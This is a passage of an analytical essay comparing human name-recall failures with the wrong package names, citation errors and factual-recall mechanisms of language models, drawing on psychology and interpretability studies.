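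Uniqueness may make names harder to recall, but it isn't the whole explanation, because names are harder to recall than other unique facts. In *Putting names to faces*, Carson, Burton and Bruce (2000) gave participants three pieces of information about each of several people: a name, a fact true only of that person, and a fact that others shared. In a surprise test, participants recalled the shared facts best, then the unique facts, and the names worst. Carson and colleagues concluded that people store names separately and can reach them only through other facts about the person, though Burton and Bruce had argued eight years earlier that this assumption was unnecessary.

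Having only one correct label also makes a failure harder to hide. A speaker who can't think of "jeans" can say "trousers", but there is usually no substitute for a name. Brédart tested this in 1993 with actors whose characters were also well known, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. When either name counted as correct, participants got stuck less often. Hanley later found that participants got stuck about equally often on people's names and on nouns that had no good alternatives. Part of the everyday difference may therefore arise because speakers can easily avoid a missing noun. This does not explain the results for "Baker" and "baker", where the missing word is the same.

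### Brennen's plausible-phonology hypothesis

Tim Brennen proposed in 1993 that names are hard to recall because so many sequences of sounds could be names. Someone who hears that a man works as a "dreaner" will suspect they misheard, but wouldn't find it odd to meet a Mr Dreaner. So a speaker who remembers only part of a surname can't work out the rest by elimination.

In Brennen's example, the first syllable "bay" and the final sound of "baker" fit only one occupation, but they fit the surnames Baker, Bader, Baner, Bater and Bazer.

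We can express the difference in terms of information. Choosing among N equally likely candidates requires log₂ N bits. Suppose there are 500 possible occupations and 50,000 possible surnames, and the speaker remembers enough of the form to rule out all but one candidate in 500.

| | Candidates | Bits needed | Bits from the remembered part | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 500 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1 |
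| Surname | 50,000 | 15.6 | 9.0 | 100 |

The same partial memory is enough to identify the occupation but falls 6.6 bits short of identifying the surname. This could explain, without any appeal to meaning, why people recall "baker" better than "Baker". It also fits well with the transmission-deficit account. A weak connection might deliver only part of a word's form, and Brennen's hypothesis explains why that part is less useful for recalling a name.

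The main difficulty with the hypothesis is deciding which names count as candidates. A speaker trying to name a colleague needs to consider only colleagues' surnames, and only one of those may start with "Bay". The hypothesis therefore works only if speakers can't easily use what they know about the person to narrow down the sounds.

Brown and McNeill's theory may explain why speakers might not reject a wrong name such as "Bazer". They supposed that a student looking for "sextant" finds words of similar form, such as "sextet", and rejects them because the definitions don't match. "Bazer" has no definition to check, so the speaker would have to remember that they know nobody called Bazer, which is hard when they can't recall their acquaintances' names.

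According to Brédart, nobody had tested the hypothesis on participants by 2017. Ramscar and colleagues (2014) had run computer simulations in which a greater variety of names created more uncertainty and made names harder to process. They noted that this variety has grown enormously over the past century. The simulations show that the mechanism could work, but not that it is why people fail to recall names.

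Harley and Bown reported in 1998 that people have more trouble recalling ordinary words with few similar-sounding neighbours, which suggests that similar words support each other. This seems to conflict with Brennen's argument, but those neighbours were words people knew, while Brennen's argument depends mainly on names that are merely possible.

A direct test would use surnames from a short list that participants had already memorised. If Brennen is right, the advantage of "baker" over "Baker" should shrink, because a remembered syllable would again identify a single candidate. If surnames are harder to recall because they lack meaning, the advantage should remain.

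The hypothesis also implies that people might be more likely to invent a surname by mistake than a noun. The theory of a speech monitor assumes that speakers can catch an error like "doard" because it is not a word. "Dreaner" would pass the same check if the speaker were looking for a surname.

### Cues that bring a name back

If a speaker can't recall a name because the link between the person and the name's sounds has failed, hearing some of those sounds should help, but learning more about the person should not. Experiments in Brédart (2018), *Which Information Helps Resolve Recall Failures for Familiar People's Names?*, largely confirm this.

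Hanley and Cowell (1988) showed people famous faces. When people knew who the person was but could not recall the name, Hanley and Cowell offered another photograph, more biographical facts, or the initials with the number of letters in each name. Only the initials helped. Brennen and colleagues (1990) asked for names from descriptions instead of faces, such as the star of the film *Gandhi*. Seeing Ben Kingsley's face did not help people who were stuck, but getting his initials did.

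Initials may also help people guess. Someone with only a vague idea of the cast of *Gandhi* could use "B. K." to choose among several actors. Recalling a name after seeing its initials is therefore stronger evidence that the name was stored if the same initials do little to help people who don't know the name.

Priming makes deliberate guessing less likely, because the helpful sounds appear in a task that seems unrelated. James and Burke (2000) had participants read aloud words that shared sounds with a target. Reading these words before the question made tip-of-the-tongue states less likely, and reading them afterwards made the states easier to resolve. Burke told Scientific American, in *Explaining Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, that people in this state have the idea and know there is a word for it, but can't retrieve the sounds.

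White, Abrams and Frame (2013) tried the same approach with names. When participants could not recall Helen Hunt's name, the experimenters asked another question that mentioned Helen Mirren, Helen Keller or Martha Stewart, and then repeated the original question. Participants were more likely to recall the name after reading either Helen's name than after reading Martha Stewart's. Helen Mirren, an actress like Hunt, worked no better than Helen Keller, so sharing an occupation added nothing. The results were broadly the same among participants who had not noticed the connection.

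Hints that shared only a first syllable with the answer did not help significantly. For Alfred Hitchcock, neither Alec Baldwin nor Albert Einstein was a significantly better hint than Herman Melville. Brennen's hypothesis would predict little benefit here, since many names start with "Al". But the experiment may have missed a small effect, and "Helen" is a much larger hint because it gives half of the answer.

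People who are stuck on a name often try a less useful strategy. In a 1973 study by Yarmey, participants first tried to recall the person's occupation, then where they usually saw the person, and later the name's initials and sounds. Brédart suggests that names sometimes come back during such a search without its help, and that people then credit the search.

### Whose names people say by mistake

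When people say a wrong name, it usually belongs to someone they know or know of. In *From Monroe to Moreau*, Brédart and Valentine (1992) studied the errors people made when naming famous faces in the laboratory. Participants replaced a rare surname with a common one more often than the reverse, and they were more likely to correct themselves after saying a common one. Brédart and Valentine had predicted both patterns from the theory that speakers monitor their own speech. Participants did not name people with common surnames any faster, which counts against the alternative explanation that common surnames are easier to retrieve.

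The same experiment produced mixed errors, such as "Monroe" for the mime artist Marcel Marceau. *Parents Accidentally Substitute Similar Sounding Sibling Names More Often than Dissimilar Names* (Griffin and Wangerman, 2013) reports that such errors were more common than chance similarity in sound would produce.

Griffin and Wangerman surveyed 334 people about how often their parents had called them by a sibling's name. Only 21% answered "never". Among those whose parents often did so, 24% had a name that started with the same sound as the sibling's, compared with 7% of those whose parents never did. Gender mattered more, as the sibling was of the same gender in 78% of the "often" group and 15% of the "never" group.

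The survey also asked about wrong names other than a sibling's. In *Similarities between the target and the intruder in naturally occurring repeated person naming errors* (Brédart and Dardenne, 2015), 72 adults each described a naming error they made repeatedly. Both studies recorded who the wrong name belonged to.

| Study | Errors | Bearer of the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Griffin and Wangerman | 121 names used by parents, excluding siblings' names | 95 relatives, 20 family pets, 1 friend, 1 person with no relationship to the parent, 4 unclear |
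| Brédart and Dardenne | 72 repeated errors | 70 people of the same kind as the target, such as another relative or colleague, and 2 of a different kind |

Three of the repeated errors involved celebrities. One participant confused the French actresses Isabelle Adjani and Sophie Marceau, and another confused the Belgian politicians Charles and Louis Michel.

Physical resemblance can't explain most of these errors. In 47% of the repeated errors, the two people's faces did not look alike at all, but in 90% the speaker usually met both people in similar or identical settings. Similar settings may also be why parents call a child by the dog's name, since they call both in the same house and for similar reasons. However, pets may be over-represented because people are likely to remember being called by the dog's name.

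Deffler, Fox and colleagues (2016), in *All my children*, found the same pattern in five studies with more than 1,700 people. Speakers called relatives by other relatives' names, and friends by other friends' names. Similarity in sound also contributed to the errors, but less.

Some speakers go through several wrong names before they reach the right one. Language Log's *Name chain nomenclature* quotes a mother of six who would call her youngest with "Stanley-David-Austin-Sven-Betty-Emmon!" The wrong names were slips, since she knew which child she wanted and reached his name in the end.

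None of the surveys shows how often people say a name that belongs to nobody. Brédart and Dardenne recruited people who had confused one person's name with another's and asked for the age and gender of both. Deffler and colleagues defined misnaming as using someone else's name. Griffin and Wangerman asked about names of "someone (or something) other than a sibling", which also implies that the name belongs to someone or something. Even if all four of their unclear answers were invented names, they would make up about 3% of the total. But a parent's invented name might never have entered the survey.

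People produce nonexistent forms while they search for a word, such as "sympoon" and "sanching". But Brown and McNeill's students listed these as words that sounded like the target, not as answers. People may also think of invented surnames and reject them before speaking, which a survey of spoken errors would not detect.

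## What do the wrong names that models produce look like?

Surveys of human naming errors mostly miss names that belong to nobody. These are easier to count in language models where an official list shows which names exist. Software packages and scholarly publications both have such lists, and the largest counts of wrong names from models come from these two areas. Counts of package names measure how often a model produces a name that belongs to nothing. References are more relevant to people's names because they include authors.

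### Invented package names

A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it often names the packages the program needs, and anyone can check whether those packages exist.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models nearly 40,000 programming questions in April 2026. About half came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. In November, Churilov looked up every suspicious name in two ways and repeated both checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented if every check failed to find it, or if someone had registered it only after the model produced it.

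In Churilov's test of five models, between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names the models mentioned did not exist. Across all five, the rate was about 2% to 3% for questions from Stack Overflow and about 5% for questions a model had written. Among models from 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The one open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, so the gap has closed at least for that model.

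The models often invented the same package names. Of the 2,282 invented names, 104 came from all five models, and these made up 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). Some agreement is natural because the models answered the same questions, but five models that put names together at random would almost never produce the same ones.

Churilov suggests two reasons for the agreement. Tutorials sometimes call a package by an informal name, and several models may have learned that name from the same pages. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has components with names such as "@ember/service", which look like package names. Models mistake these real names for the names of separate packages and tell users to install them, although Ember supplies the components only as part of its main package.

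Of the 104 shared names, 54 are a single edit away from the name of a real package, and these 54 account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions. Whether this is strong evidence that models tend to get real names wrong by one letter depends on how many real package names exist.

### Crowded name spaces

We can call "Levitt" a near miss for "Leavitt" because we know Leavitt was the target. An invented package name has no known target, so Churilov compared each one with every name in the registries. At the time, npm listed about 4.2 million names and PyPI 857,000. With so many names registered, an invented name can easily be close to a real one by accident.

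The risk grows quickly with the number of edits allowed. An invented name of eight characters, each one of 26 letters, ten digits or a hyphen, has about 620 strings one edit away. Replacing one character gives 8 × 36 = 288 strings, deleting one gives up to 8, and inserting one gives 325. More than 100,000 strings are two edits away.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of these nearby strings is the name of a real package. The chance that at least one neighbour is real is then

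- within one edit: 1 − 0.9999^620 ≈ 6%
- within two edits: 1 − 0.9999^100,000 > 99.9%.

Real names cluster around common words and abbreviations rather than being spread this evenly, and models are likely to use the same words and abbreviations when they invent a name. In Churilov's data, 81 of the 104 shared names were within two edits of a real package, which is why Churilov remarks that a distance of two "says little".

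A distance of one is a stricter test, but it also needs a chance baseline, which Churilov does not give. Real packages could provide one. If about half of them also had a neighbour one edit away, it would be unremarkable that 54 of the 104 invented names do. npm has about five times as many real names as the Python registry, yet only 5 of the 16 invented JavaScript names have a one-edit neighbour, compared with 49 of the 88 Python names. This is only slight evidence that crowding is not the whole explanation, because 16 names are a small sample and four of them are Ember components, which Churilov put in a separate category.

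The real name closest to an invented one may also be unrelated to the user's problem. An invented name one letter away from a popular package that would have solved the problem is probably a near miss, but if the closest name belongs to an abandoned package with some other purpose, the resemblance is probably an accident. A fairer count would therefore measure the distance to packages that could have solved the problem.

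### Correct code counted as error

Some names that researchers have counted as invented were correct. Many Python packages have one name for installing them and another for importing them into a program. For example, programmers install "scikit-learn" but write "import sklearn". Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct import names as invented packages. They also relied on outdated package lists that left out some packages that already existed.

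| Step in Churilov's correction | Names |
|---|---|
| Suspected inventions in the earlier versions | 3,445 |
| Fragments of code and other extraction errors | −696 |
| Names that the registries would not accept | −231 |
| Correct import names of real packages | −54 |
| Packages that already existed when the model named them | −161 |
| Unclear cases | −21 |
| Invented names | 2,282 |

The correction removed a third of the suspected inventions and lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth. It also removed 26 names from the list shared by all five models, because those names had appeared only in correct import statements.

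A similar problem may affect the most striking figure on near misses. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models 2,794 programming tasks each in Rust, a language whose packages are called crates. They extracted 48,494 crate names from the answers and counted 22.23% as nonexistent. Many of these were names of components of a larger library. Of the rest, 86.48% were within five edits of a real crate's name, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that most were minor variations on real names.

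Five edits is a generous limit for short names, because any two names of up to five letters are within five edits of each other, even if they have no letters in common.

The way the researchers extracted the names raises a more serious doubt. One of their rules treats whatever comes before a double colon as a crate, but in Rust it can also be a type, which defines a kind of data. Programmers usually write type names as joined words with capitals, such as "HttpResponse". Several of the supposedly invented names look exactly like type names from ordinary code, put in lower case.

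| Counted as an invented crate | Possible source in correct code |
|---|---|
| httpresponse | "HttpResponse", a type for replies from a web server |
| genericarray | "GenericArray", a type that the real crate "generic-array" provides |
| myenum | "MyEnum", a placeholder name for a type defined in the same program |
| ttcplistener | A tab character followed by "TcpListener", a type in Rust's standard library |

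The last example is part of a pattern. Five of the ten most frequent "crates" consist of the letter "t" and the name of a standard type. Another is "tu32", from "u32", a type for whole numbers. Computers often store a tab as a backslash followed by "t". If the extraction program dropped only the backslash, any indented line that began with such a type would have produced an invented crate.

This explanation is an inference from Zheng and colleagues' rules and examples. They don't propose it themselves, and someone would have to examine the generated programs to confirm it. They acknowledge that their method may mistake other parts of a program for crates. In 33% of the cases they compared with real names, the supposedly invented name lacked a hyphen that the nearest real crate had. They attribute this to models joining words with capitals where Rust's package names use hyphens. But "GenericArray"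 is the correct name of a type, so a model that writes it may be naming the type rather than forgetting a hyphen.

Two of their other results also fit the explanation. In one family of models, the smallest had an error rate of 20.41% and the largest, with 64 times as many parameters, had 20.07%. When the researchers raised the largest model's temperature from 0 to 5, which should make its choices far more random, the rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10%. If these were failures of memory, larger models should make fewer and random sampling should cause more, whereas correct types that look like errors would be common at any size. Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that all the models had seen too little Rust in training.

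Until someone repeats the study with stricter extraction, the figure of 86.48% is poor evidence that the wrong names models produce are close to real ones. It is also hard to compare with earlier work. In Python and JavaScript, nearly half of the names that models invented in 2024 were six or more edits from a real one, but those names may simply have been longer.

### A wrong record or one wrong field

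References let us see which parts of an answer go wrong together. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for BibTeX references to 931 papers. BibTeX puts the title, authors, year and other details into separate fields. The models received each paper's title and first author and could search the web. Only 50.9% of the 2,793 references were correct in every field. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

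Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of error. In one, the model gives the record of a different paper. For example, they asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper by Yamashita on where cancer returns after surgery to remove a kidney and ureter. It gave another paper that Yamashita had published that year on the same disease, in a different journal. In the other, the model identifies the right paper but gets one or two details wrong. For instance, Gemini gave the pages of a well-known conference paper as 539–547 instead of 548–556, but everything else they checked was correct.

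The difference is like that between choosing the wrong person and misspelling the right person's name. If a model selects an entire wrong record, several fields should be wrong at once, so Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often an error in one field came with an error in another.

| If this field is wrong | This field is also wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Title | 0.71 |
| Title | Author | 0.33 |
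| Author | Year | 0.74 |
| Author | Journal or conference | 0.77 |
| Year | Journal or conference | 0.87 |
| Journal or conference | DOI (the paper's permanent identifier) | 0.98 |

They take the difference between the first two rows as a sign of two separate patterns. But titles were wrong more than twice as often as authors, in 19.4% of references compared with 8.9%, and this alone accounts for the difference. Both rows describe the same references, in which title and author are both wrong:

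0.71 × 8.9% ≈ 0.33 × 19.4% ≈ 6.3% of all references.

If errors in the title and author were independent, they would occur together in 1.7% of references. Some papers are harder than others, which also makes errors coincide, so repeating the calculation separately for highly cited, rarely cited and recent papers raises the expected rate to about 2.2%. The two errors actually coincide almost three times as often as that.

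Even so, these errors do not necessarily come from a wrong record. Missing fields also count as wrong, and they were much more common (10.1%) than fields with invented content or content from another paper (2.8% combined). In 23 cases, the model returned no usable reference, so every field counted as wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the 1,372 faulty references and found that 895 had errors in only one or two fields. In 14, at least three fields clearly came from another paper, and the other 463 were mixed. The 14 may be an undercount. In the Yamashita example, the classification treated the volume, issue and page numbers as invented, although they fit the wrong journal. The question also supplied the title and first author, which left little room for choosing a wrong paper. Wrong records could be much more common when a model has to find the paper from a description.

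When models got the first author's surname right but made an error elsewhere in the list, the error was more often an omission or a formatting difference than a wrong name. The first author's surname was correct in 90.7% of references, and all the surnames were correct in 79.6%. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 310 references in which the first surname was correct but the full list was not. In 33% the model had left authors out, and in 27% the names differed only in formatting. Another 17% had extra authors, and 23% had largely different authors. These last two groups contain the wrong names and make up about 124 references, or 4% of the total.

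The models also confused related journals, giving *JCO Oncology Practice* for the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* and *Physical Review A* for *Physical Review Letters*. Each wrong journal resembles the right one in both subject and name, as in a mixed error. But publishers deliberately give related journals similar names, so a model that chose at random among a publisher's physics journals would often produce the same resemblance. Human slips involving "downstairs" and "downtown" present the same difficulty.

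### Invented references in published papers

Wrong references also occur outside experiments, in published papers. They show which errors authors and reviewers miss, but it is often unclear whether a model produced them.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 false references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The company GPTZero found the references with an automated tool, and its staff checked them by hand. The paper classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Another four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. Two contained placeholders, including an author called "Firstname Lastname", and the last had a plausible but nonexistent title.

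The way these references were selected probably exaggerates the share that are complete inventions. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPTZero's tool on 467 false references from real manuscripts, and it missed 129 of them. A tool that searches for each reference may be most likely to miss those that resemble a real paper. The tool also wrongly flagged 1,358 of 2,889 genuine references, so the manual check was essential.

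Ansari also reports that each of the 100 references combined several kinds of error. This follows from the method, because Ansari gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category. Ansari was the only person to classify them.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, shows how much extraction errors can distort such counts. The first version of the study reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about AI could not be traced. It had extracted the references from PDF files, where missing spaces can join an identifier to the text that follows it. İlter then read the references from the papers' source files and searched for the doubtful ones again. Only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 references that the first version had classified as false. At least 652 of those 939 were correct, and 208 seem to have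 been pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

İlter calls nine of the 13 fabricated references chimeric because they combine details of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites a real system called ContrastiveMix but lists the authors as Lin, Chen and Liu instead of Do, Lee and Hwang. İlter's automatic check initially classified eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. This supports the suspicion that automated searches overlook near misses.

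The proportions that Ansari and İlter report are not directly comparable. Ansari calls a reference a complete invention if no detail matches a real work, whereas İlter looked for the real work behind each false title. Searching harder for a source will turn up more mixtures and fewer inventions. Also, 11 of İlter's 13 cases came from two papers, so they may reflect the habits of two groups of authors.

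Ordinary citation mistakes are a useful comparison. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined references in computing education research published since 2021. They manually classified 828 references whose listed authors seemed to differ from the publisher's records. In 229 of these, the paper was correct and the database was wrong. Another 225 had real errors in the author list, mostly missing names, which are also common when people copy references by hand.

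Clearly invented references were rarer but increasing. At one major conference, Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Elsewhere in the same field, they found the real title "Conversing with Copilot" credited to three people who had not written it. One of the three names seemed to be a distorted version of a well-known researcher's.

Shi and colleagues divide errors in author lists into four types, and published references contain examples of each.

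| Type | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Added author | Kyle Richardson appears among the authors of a paper by Zayne Sprague and others | Ansari |
| Missing author | Huang and Liu are missing from the middle of a list that begins with Ryan Krueger | Denny and colleagues |
| Altered name | Ceyda Turan instead of Cigdem Turan | İlter |
| Entirely wrong list | Lin, Chen and Liu instead of Do, Lee and Hwang | İlter |

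Of these error types, only the altered name clearly resembles one particular correct name in form. An added author may be a sensible guess, since researchers in the same field often work together. Shi and colleagues created the 1,000 author errors in their main test set themselves, so the types do not show how often models make each error.

It is also hard to show that an invented author's name belongs to no real person. A package name can be checked against a registry, but there is no complete list of people. "Lin" and "Chen" are so common that researchers with those surnames certainly exist, probably including some in the right field. We can usually show only that the named people did not write the paper.

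### Errors that models may have copied

A model can also reproduce a wrong name that it has learned. Ansari traced one of the 100 false references to the first version of an earlier preprint, which cited the same nonexistent paper. A later version of the preprint corrected the reference. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from the preprint and reproduced it, though a person could also have copied it.

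İlter found a wrong author with a similar history. One survey attributes a 2023 feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A." instead of the journalists Chris Stokel-Walker and Richard Van Noorden. The name seems to come from the credit for the feature's illustrator, Paweł Jońca, which suggests that software took the wrong name from the web page and stored it as the author's. To a reader who hadn't seen that credit, "Jo, A." would look invented.

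In such cases, the model may have accurately recalled what it learned. The same applies to an informal package name learned from a tutorial. A resemblance between the wrong name and the right one then shows how the original error arose, not how the model retrieves names.

Shortened names can also make a wrong name misleadingly similar to the right one. The false reference that changed Cigdem Turan to Ceyda Turan also changed her co-author Nico Andersen to Nora Andersen. Both wrong first names begin with the right letter, which people in a tip-of-the-tongue state can also recall without the rest of a name. But many reference lists give only initials, and someone who saw "C. Turan" and "N. Andersen" and had to supply full first names could easily guess Ceyda and Nora with no memory of the other letters. The wrong first names are not even very close by edit distance, since Ceyda is four changes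 from Cigdem and Nora is three from Nico.

### Which resemblances survive a fair count

The wrong names often resemble the right ones in meaning, but good guesses would too. The Yamashita paper has the right author and year, but the question had supplied the author, so getting the author right doesn't show that the model did more than guess.

The evidence for resemblance in form is weaker. The best evidence is the 54 package names one edit away from a real one, because Churilov removed the most obvious extraction errors and all five models produced these names. It is still unknown whether 54 is more than chance would predict. The altered first names of authors are suggestive, but there are only a few, and initials could explain them.

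Two findings are better supported. Models repeatedly invent the same package names, so the inventions are not purely random, which suggests the models have learned something in common. Errors in different parts of a reference also occur together more often than the paper's difficulty seems to explain, although missing information accounts for some of this. Both findings could be true even if the wrong names did not resemble the right ones.

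None of these studies tested whether a model can name a person, such as Leavitt, from a description. Their counts therefore can't show how often a model that fails at this gives a colleague's name, a misspelling or a name that belongs to nobody.

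## How does a language model turn a description into a name?

The question about the period-luminosity relation mentions one thing and asks for a fact about it, namely who discovered it. Researchers who study factual recall in language models use many questions of this form. They call the thing mentioned the subject. The answer can be a person, a city or a company.

The standard account has three steps. The model first combines the subject's tokens into one set of activations at the last subject token, where MLP layers add associated facts. Information about which fact is requested then moves to the final position of the prompt, where the answer has to begin. Finally, attention at that position extracts the matching fact from the subject's activations.

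Most of the evidence comes from questions that the models answered correctly, so it shows more about how recall works than about how it fails. Most of the experiments also score only the first token of the answer, so they can explain more about how a model arrives at "Henrietta" than about how it continues to "Leavitt".

### Where facts about the subject enter

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It works as follows:

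1. The investigator runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and records all its activations. The model answers "Seattle".
2. The investigator runs the prompt again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls, because the model has lost information about the subject.
3. The investigator repeats the noisy run, but restores the original activations at one position in one layer.

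The effect of those activations is

effect = P(Seattle | noisy run with one restoration) − P(Seattle | noisy run).

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at the subject's last token in layer 15, about a third of the way through the model, recovered 8.7 of those. At that token, restoring the output of the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the output of attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

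They then tried to change a fact at the place they had found. They treated a weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that maps a key k for the subject to a value v that holds the subject's properties, so that Wk ≈ v. By changing W in a single layer, they could make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. In a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the facts.

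This is weaker evidence about where the model stores facts than it seems. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the traces of many individual facts do not show the pattern found in the average. The edits also carried over poorly to synonyms and to symmetrical statements of the same fact, so they seem to change an association between particular tokens. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits can succeed in layers other than the ones identified by tracing. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can influence an answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

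### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which activations matter, but not how information travels from the subject to the answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this by blocking the possible routes in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by". The three-step account given above comes from this paper.

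| Step | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding facts to the subject | Switch off ten early MLP layers at the subject's last token | The share of top-ranked tokens related to the subject falls by about 88% |
| Passing on what the question asks | Stop the final position from attending to the rest of the prompt | The probability of the answer falls by 35% to 45% |
| Extracting the answer | Stop the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers | The probability of the answer falls by up to 60% |

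To see which facts the model had added, Geva and colleagues treated the activations at the subject's last token as the model's final output and converted them into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, almost half of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

The right answer was usually far down this ranking, at about position 1,000 on average, and attention moved it to the top. So attention does more than copy the most prominent fact about the subject. But this extraction was visible in only 68.2% of the prompts. In 31.3% of them, MLP layers at the final position also promoted the answer, often after attention had done so.

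If the Leavitt question works the same way, the activations at the end of "period-luminosity relation" would favour tokens such as "Henrietta", "Leavitt", "Harvard" and perhaps "Cannon". If the model extracted the wrong one, it could give a colleague's name. The model would not need a separate store of people arranged by meaning, like the index Fromkin proposed for human speakers.

The account also predicts that a subject's activations can help answer different questions about it, because they contain many facts at once. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. They replaced one name with another, for example "SLIB" with "JDeveloper", in questions about who developed the software, and recorded how the activations halfway through the model changed. They then added that change to the model's activations on a question about SLIB's programming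 language. If the prediction is right, the model should respond as if the question were about JDeveloper.

It did so only in part. Chen and colleagues measured how much the replacement shifted the model's preference between Oracle Corporation, which develops JDeveloper, and Java, the language it is written in. The transferred change removed 45% of the error of predicting no shift in a small Qwen model and 49% in a small Llama model. But it mainly reproduced the part of the shift that was the same for both questions.

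An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that naming JDeveloper raises Oracle's score relative to Java's by 4 points in the question about the developer and by 2 points in the question about the language. The shared shift is 3 points towards Oracle, and each question adds 1 point towards its own answer. A transfer that shifts both questions by 3 points is off by 1 point each time, while predicting no shift is off by 3 points on average. The transfer removes two-thirds of the error without helping to choose the answer that fits the question. In the small Llama model, the error in the question-specific part of the shift grew by 11.4%.

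These results come from small models that were very unlikely to give any of the scored answers. In the original experiments, the median combined probability of those answers was at most about 1 in 40,000. The experiments therefore do not refute the three-step account for well-known facts, but they suggest that the subject's activations are not a complete list from which the model can pick the answer to any question.

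### Several sources add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, changed the account of the last step. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and looked at its attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer that each move information between positions. Four kinds of component contributed to the score of the right answer:

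- Some heads read facts from the subject, whatever the question asks. A head that extracts sports promoted "basketball" even when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from.
- Some heads read only what kind of answer the question wants. When it asks for a country, they promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers promote many answers of the right kind.

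Most of these components could not find the answer alone. Together, they boost the right answer most because it is both a fact about the subject and the right kind of answer.

The model turns the total scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

P(token) = exp(score of token) / Σ exp(score of each token).

In an invented example, four tokens are candidates to begin the answer to the Leavitt question. "Cepheid" is the type of star the rule applies to, and "Galileo" is a famous discoverer with no connection to the rule.

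| First token | Support from the subject | Support from the kind of answer | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henrietta | 4 | 2 | 6 | 81% |
| Annie | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11% |
| Cepheid | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4% |
| Galileo | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% |

If the subject's contribution to "Henrietta" falls from 4 to 1.5, the name's total drops to 3.5 and its probability to 26%. "Annie" then leads with 43%. The model would answer with the name of Leavitt's colleague Cannon because one contribution to "Henrietta" was too weak, even though nothing had strengthened "Annie". Dell's model of speech also adds up several sources of activation, but it includes feedback, whereas a language model's layers run in only one direction while it computes a token.

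Chughtai and colleagues found that incorrect facts about the subject and incorrect answers of the right kind both ranked high in the model's output, which fits this explanation. However, they selected prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually first. They did not test whether an imbalance between the sources causes the model to answer incorrectly.

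### One neuron for one person?

A model also needs a way to link "Barack Obama", a misspelling of his name and a nickname to the same person. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that each stand for one person or thing. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar neurons in language models and calls them entity cells.

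They gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", which mention the same entity in different contexts. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they looked for the neuron in the MLP layers that responded most strongly and consistently. The measure was

stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation of activation,

after adjusting for how active each neuron is on ordinary prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 99% of the selected neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

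Yona and colleagues then interfered with these neurons in two ways. In the ablation test, they multiplied a neuron's activation by a number lowered step by step from 1 to −3. Doing this to the neuron they had found for Obama reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect, including 26 of the 48 found for people.

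In the injection test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activated the neuron at the X. They used 109 questions for which the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most probable when the name was present.

| What the investigators supplied at the X | Right answer among the top five |
|---|---|
| Average activations for all entities | 1.8% |
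| The same average plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| The same average plus the right entity's neuron | 63.3% |

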